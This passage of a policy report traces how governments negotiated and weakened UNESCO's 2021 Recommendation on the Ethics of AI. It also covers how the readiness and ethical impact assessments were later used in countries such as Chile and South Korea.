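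Russia also proposed adding the words "on a voluntary basis". Several states thought this was already obvious, but the committee accepted them. The addition had little legal effect, since the text was already non-binding and the duty to report remained. When the committee turned to the next paragraph, on companies, delegates used the addition to argue against weakening that paragraph much, since the whole text was now explicitly voluntary. Russia reserved its position on that paragraph too, saying it might have difficulty implementing parts of the Recommendation.

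### Discrimination and gender

The experts' draft listed prohibited grounds of discrimination in three places, and each list included sexual orientation and gender identity. At the April session, the states could not agree on a list. A working group drew one up, but the full committee did not approve it. The states later accepted the working group's list in informal talks.

The final list of grounds omits sexual orientation, gender identity, sex and indigenous origin. It adds race, colour and descent, which the experts had left out, and ends with "any other grounds". The rapporteur did not report who opposed the omitted terms.

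The closing phrase is a weak substitute because it lets governments cite the Recommendation if they want to protect gay people, but does not require any government to protect them. It was not much of a concession either, because the experts' list had already ended with "or other status". The new list also replaced part of a separate list of sensitive personal data, so governments no longer have to give special protection to data on people's sexual life or trade union membership, unless they choose to count these among "any other characteristics".

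Russia objected to the term "gender diversity" in a paragraph about AI research, arguing that not all countries recognise the concept, and suggested "gender equality" or a mention of boys and men. The other states kept the original wording and the emphasis on women and girls, who they said face particular difficulties in AI.

### What survived, and who objected

The experts' rule against giving AI systems legal personality had strong support. Japan objected that there was no international consensus on the question and that it might matter in future, so the text should not close the discussion.

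Governments also kept the paragraph on human interconnectedness but softened it. The UK asked where the idea came from, and the answer was Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. The experts' version emphasized the loss that everyone suffers when some people are harmed. The June text describes a whole that "thrives" when all its parts can thrive, and the value's title refers to peaceful, just and interconnected societies instead of harmony and peace.

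Protection for whistle-blowers was added after the September draft, during either the revision or the negotiation. Most states wanted to keep it because some countries may treat whistle-blowers as a threat. Russia and Iran said that their laws made no distinction for whistle-blowers and that the provision would therefore be meaningless there.

Singapore's other reservation was about the experts' statement that transparency may require sharing code or datasets when human rights are seriously threatened. It pointed out that the text did not specify who should receive them, and that a general requirement could harm privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. This was one of the better objections, but the committee kept the sentence and still did not name a recipient.

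Russia's longest list of complaints was about the ethical impact assessment and the readiness assessment, UNESCO's method for measuring how prepared a country is. It wanted both to be available only "upon request" and said that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Other states answered that UNESCO often develops such methods, and that the text now offered them only to "interested" states, which was already a concession. The experts had also wanted UNESCO to publish a comparative index on AI ethics policies, but this was dropped from the text.

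Iran's objections were mostly about power between states. It wanted a reference to "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions, because they hold back AI in the countries they target. Most states thought the subject was outside UNESCO's mandate. Iran also wanted states, and not only people, to be informed about algorithmic decisions, for reasons of national security. It did get the preamble to mention the UN Charter, multilateralism and the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development.

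### Was the final text weaker?

The experts' September draft said that governments and others "must" respect the Recommendation's principles, and the negotiation changed this to "should". Public authorities now have to open their ethical impact assessments to the public only "where appropriate". The experts had asked governments to prevent monopolies in AI and intervene where they exist, but the June text covers only abuse of a dominant position. In the list of ethical issues, the states replaced "weaponization" with "dual use" and "security and policing". They also added that the Recommendation aims to stimulate the "peaceful use" of AI. In *UNESCO’s Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, Kaushik (2021) guessed that this refers to warfare and complained that nobody had explained it.

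But the June text also contains several prohibitions and safeguards that the experts had not written:

- A public authority should prohibit a use of AI if its own assessment finds that this use would violate the state's human rights obligations.
- Developers should test systems that may threaten human rights before they put them on the market.
- Nobody should use AI where the damage to the environment would be disproportionate.
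- Governments should assess how AI affects the owners of works used to train it.
- Indigenous peoples' control over their own data deserves respect, a point missing from the draft that Indigenous participants had criticised in 2020.

Governments also improved the section on conflicts between principles. They replaced the experts' contradictory advice on trade-offs with a requirement that any limit on human rights have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate, a test lawyers already know how to apply.

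Overall, the negotiation strengthened the rules on how people should use AI but weakened the means of holding governments to them. The Recommendation depends on persuasion, so losing the index may matter more than losing a few instances of "must", because a published comparison would have put some pressure on the states that did least.

In August, Global Partners Digital still objected to undefined terms. It also wanted human oversight wherever an AI decision could have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights, not mainly in extreme cases. In April it had also warned that listing about 100 detailed policy recommendations in no order of priority would make the important ones hard to find. Governments did nothing about this, and the June text has as many numbered paragraphs as the September draft.

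Some of the edits created new problems. In September the experts had named independent courts as one of the mechanisms for overseeing AI, but the revised Recommendation includes the independent judiciary among the users of AI that need oversight. Kaushik asked how a data protection authority could supervise a court.

### The vote in November

The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021, according to UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). Kaushik gives the 24th, the last day of the session, and describes the vote as unanimous among all 193 members. Given the reservations in June, unanimity meant only that no state was willing to block the text, even if some disagreed with it.

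Russia, China and others raised further technical amendments at the Conference, according to Japan's communications ministry (総務省), but many countries welcomed the text and the substance did not change. The differences from the June text are minor edits. For instance, the section on scope now has "ethical impact assessment" in lower case. Russia had asked for this in June, though UNESCO's editors may simply have preferred it. Some developing countries said at the Conference that they hoped for help in applying the Recommendation.

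## What members did to put the Recommendation into practice

UNESCO began to organise this help within weeks of the vote by convening a second panel, the High-Level Expert Group on the Implementation of the Recommendation. The economist Dietmar Harhoff has been a member since December 2021, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Bucharest Conference on “Building a Global Ethical Framework for AI”* (2022). The panel had more than 20 members, who served in a personal capacity. Its task, in the words of a UNESCO flyer, was to help develop "innovative tools and methodologies".

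The experts did less of the writing than in 2020. According to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), the Secretariat did the research and wrote the first draft of the readiness assessment, and the experts split into five sub-groups to comment on it.

It is unclear how many of the original 24 served again. Ruttkamp-Bloem helped develop the implementation tools, according to a biography that accompanies HCSS's 2025 report on military AI, *Responsible by Design*, so she was probably on the new panel, though the biography doesn't mention it. UNESCO also asked IRCAI, the Ljubljana centre that had helped summarise the 2020 consultation, to support the panel.

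### The readiness assessment

In *유네스코 「인공지능 윤리 권고」 이행을 위한 한국의 ‘준비도 평가’* (2024), a paper for UNESCO's Korean commission, the expert group's rapporteur, Sang Wook Yi, traces the idea of a readiness assessment to governments' comments on the draft Recommendation. Many governments agreed with its policy proposals but said they lacked the money or administrative capacity to carry them out. Some did not know how to turn the principles into policies that suited their own institutions.

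UNESCO launched the readiness assessment in Prague in December 2022 and published it the following year. An independent consultant or research organisation does most of the work, with help from a national team of officials, academics, companies, civil society groups and UNESCO staff. They start with five general questions, such as whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services. They then cover five "dimensions":

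| Dimension | Examples of what the team reports |
|---|---|
| Legal | Laws on data protection, public procurement and access to information |
| Social and cultural | Policies on equality, public trust, the environment, health and culture |
| Scientific and educational | AI-related PhDs per head, courses on AI ethics |
| Economic | Share of job adverts that require AI skills |
| Technical | Internet access, electricity supply, distance to the nearest data centre |

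The best questions ask what a government has done after announcing a policy. If a country has a national AI strategy, the team must report whether the strategy has a budget, a body in charge and provisions for monitoring, and whether anyone has assessed how well it works. Other indicators have little to do with ethics. Yi says the economic ones are included because ethical oversight costs public money, so a country's general wealth matters.

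An annex to the Portuguese edition, UNESCO's *Metodologia de Avaliação de Prontidão* (2023), sets out the process for UNESCO's field offices:

1. UNESCO secures high-level political support, so that ministries will cooperate, and sets up the national team.
2. It holds a launch event, trains the team and agrees a timetable.
3. A workshop halfway through deals with missing information, if necessary by going back to senior officials.
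4. The team presents a draft report to a wider group for comment.
5. UNESCO publishes the final report with a "roadmap" of the institutions and policies that the country should build or improve.

The country can ask for another assessment later to measure its progress. UNESCO stresses that it does not want to rank countries, although it may compare them on specific topics. This is much weaker than the comparative index the experts had proposed, which governments dropped.

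### Chile, from assessment to bill

Chile was the first country to complete the assessment and publish its report, according to indicelatam.cl, the website of a Latin American AI index. UNESCO hired a Chilean consultancy, Foresight, which worked directly with a government ministry. The process had four phases and took less than a year.

UNESCO later announced that Chile had launched a national AI policy and introduced an AI bill "following UNESCO's recommendations". The bill, which the government sent to Congress in May 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and bans those it considers unacceptably risky. This approach owes at least as much to the European Union's AI Act as to UNESCO. The assessment may well have shaped the new policy and the bill, but Chile already wanted to regulate AI and had adopted its first AI policy in 2021, before the assessment.

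Elsewhere, some governments have received flattering results. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* describes strong data protection and cybersecurity laws and a leading regional position on readiness indicators. UNESCO prepared the assessment with the country's National Artificial Intelligence Agency. The agency has an obvious interest in a good report, and UNESCO needs its cooperation to get the data, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

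### The ethical impact assessment

Unlike the readiness assessment, which covers a whole country, UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) covers a single AI system. It is mainly for officials who buy AI for public bodies, because purchasing is one of the main ways algorithms reach sensitive public services. Companies can use it too.

The officials first describe the system and the problem they want it to solve. They explain whether they considered a solution without AI, and whether a simpler AI method would do. The Secretariat had put essentially the same two questions to the experts in April 2020. They must also say whether they intend to use the system for social scoring or mass surveillance, and whether anyone else could adapt it for those purposes. The question about adaptation is a useful addition to the Recommendation's ban, but the section on prohibited uses still does not define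 social scoring or mass surveillance.

Next, they name the person with the final say over the project and plan whom to consult, including those with the least power to influence it. The rest of the form covers UNESCO's principles in seven chapters. In each, the project team describes its safeguards and then lists possible benefits and harms. For safety, for example, the team must explain how it would know if someone had corrupted the training data. It rates each harm by:

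- gravity, from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic"
- the people or other living things affected, and for how long
- how far anyone could remedy it
- likelihood

The team then decides what else to do about each harm and specifies the extreme cases in which it would stop the system immediately. The officials can use the answers to choose a supplier, write conditions into the contract or change the design. They should return to the form regularly once the system is in use.

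A buyer often can't answer the technical questions, so UNESCO suggests sending them to the bidders, who then assess their own products. Officials can reduce the risk by turning the answers into contractual obligations, but this safeguard depends on officials recognising bad answers. UNESCO encourages public bodies to publish the completed form but does not require it.

The form also differs from the negotiated text in small ways. Governments had removed sexual orientation from the Recommendation's grounds of discrimination, but the form mentions it in a question about the project team's diversity. Teams must also say whether they tested the system on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, the intersectional approach that the organisers of the 2020 citizen workshops had wanted. It is not known whether UNESCO's staff or the new experts made these additions.

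### How many countries have taken part

In 2023 UNESCO planned to support more than 50 countries, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. By August 2024 it had reached that number, but Yi counted only four completed assessments, in Brazil, Chile, Morocco and Senegal. Another 51 were under way, including 18 in Africa and 12 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

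Yi also noted that the Netherlands was the only technologically advanced country on the list. The United States, China, Canada, Britain, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had all stayed out. He thought such countries saw the exercise as unnecessary or even a nuisance, since it might contradict their existing strategies. Although he had helped draft the Recommendation, he saw no pressing reason for his own country to take part.

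India has since become an important exception, releasing its report at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026 (CADE, *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*). Bangladesh's report, UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*, appeared in November 2025. Kazakhstan started its assessment in May 2026 (AI Spectrum India, *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology*, 2026), and Ukraine has launched one with a consulting firm (PMCG, *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*). It is unclear how many of the 51 have now finished.

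Progress partly depends on donors. In June 2023 the European Commission agreed to a €4 million budget for implementing the Recommendation, according to a mailing-list notice from OSGeo (2023). A private foundation supported the Indian report. UNESCO also competes to some extent with the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which runs its own national AI assessments. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) drew on 26 completed assessments, and ten more were under way.

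The Secretariat expected governments to report to UNESCO every four years, so their first reports were due in 2025. It is unclear what those reports showed. A government's account of its own conduct is also weaker evidence than a readiness report, which at least involves an outside consultant.

The departure of the United States at the end of December 2026 will further narrow the Recommendation's reach, because states outside UNESCO do not have to report to it. In the lecture *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, Ruttkamp-Bloem (2023) pointed out that groups in the United States and China file the large majority of AI patents. But American companies sell to governments everywhere, and any of those governments can include questions from UNESCO's impact assessment in a tender. The assessment may therefore matter more to American firms than their government's membership does.

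### What the members did next

Yi Zeng, who had coordinated a working group in 2020, was among the first members to act. *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022), a page from his institute, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, lists four projects, including an online service for comparing the Recommendation with other AI principles and a study of whether AI applications justify their carbon emissions. The projects were voluntary and were not UNESCO programmes.

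According to the same page, Zeng also represented China in the intergovernmental consultations, so he worked on the text first as an independent expert and then for a government. UNESCO's rules did not obviously forbid this, and a negotiator who understood the draft was probably useful to everyone. But it shows that members did not necessarily stay independent after the drafting ended.

Ruttkamp-Bloem became chair of COMEST, the commission whose study had led to the Recommendation. She, Al-Abdulkarim and Zeng also joined the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body started with 38 experts in October 2023, according to the Swedish Research Council's *Umeå professor new member of the United Nations AI Body* (2023). Gill became the Secretary-General's envoy on technology in 2022, and his office supported the body's work.

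The advisory body dealt more with institutions than with values. Its United Nations report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, a global fund and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The UN General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. Former members of the expert group therefore helped design permanent bodies of a kind that the Recommendation lacks, although they were only a few of the advisory body's many members.

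UNESCO used the format again in 2024, when it appointed another group of 24 experts to draft a recommendation on neurotechnology, which covers devices that read or alter activity in the nervous system. The General Conference adopted that text in November 2025. The main visible difference was that the new group had two co-chairs, the legal scholar Nita Farahany and the neuroscientist Hervé Chneiweiss, while the AI group had one chair. UNESCO had already addressed part of this subject in the AI Recommendation, which has provisions on brain-computer interfaces.

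### Has the Recommendation changed anything?

UNESCO's case rests largely on the two assessments. In a 2023 brochure, Gabriela Ramos, then the official in charge, wrote that they would "ensure real change on the ground" and that the Recommendation signalled the end of self-regulation by companies. UNESCO (2023) also promised an online observatory and a network of experts to help governments.

One objection is that governments, instead of companies, now regulate themselves. They decide whether to have a readiness assessment and what to do with the results, and no one penalises them for ignoring the assessment. Ruttkamp-Bloem warned in her lecture that corporate self-regulation can become "ethics blue-washing", a show of ethics that hides human rights violations. A government could use a readiness report in much the same way.

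Events after 2021 also count against the stronger claims. Ramos herself complained in the foreword to the impact assessment that companies had released generative AI products before anyone had full assurances about their safety, which suggests that self-regulation had not ended. In September 2026, UNESCO's deputy head, Åsa Regnér, said at a forum in Riyadh that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI (杨, 2026, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*).

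Yi is more positive, arguing that the Recommendation anticipated later debates by stressing diversity and by calling for AI education for users and policymakers, not only developers. But he also says that ChatGPT's errors and toxic output made the world notice the need for such education, so his account shows that the Recommendation was early, not that it was influential.

Yi's better evidence is from South Korea, where a government research institute published a draft framework for assessing the ethical impact of AI services in November 2023 and a final version in 2024. The framework drew on UNESCO's method, and Yi calls it a leading example of putting the Recommendation into practice. He adds that Korea had been developing its own AI ethics policies since 2020, so here too UNESCO influenced a government that was already interested.

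The examples of Korea and Chile suggest that the Recommendation is useful as a source of policy content for governments that have already decided to act. There is less evidence that it persuades reluctant governments to act. It would be convincing if a public body had abandoned or redesigned an AI system because of an ethical impact assessment, but Yi, who reviewed the follow-up work in some detail, does not mention such a case.
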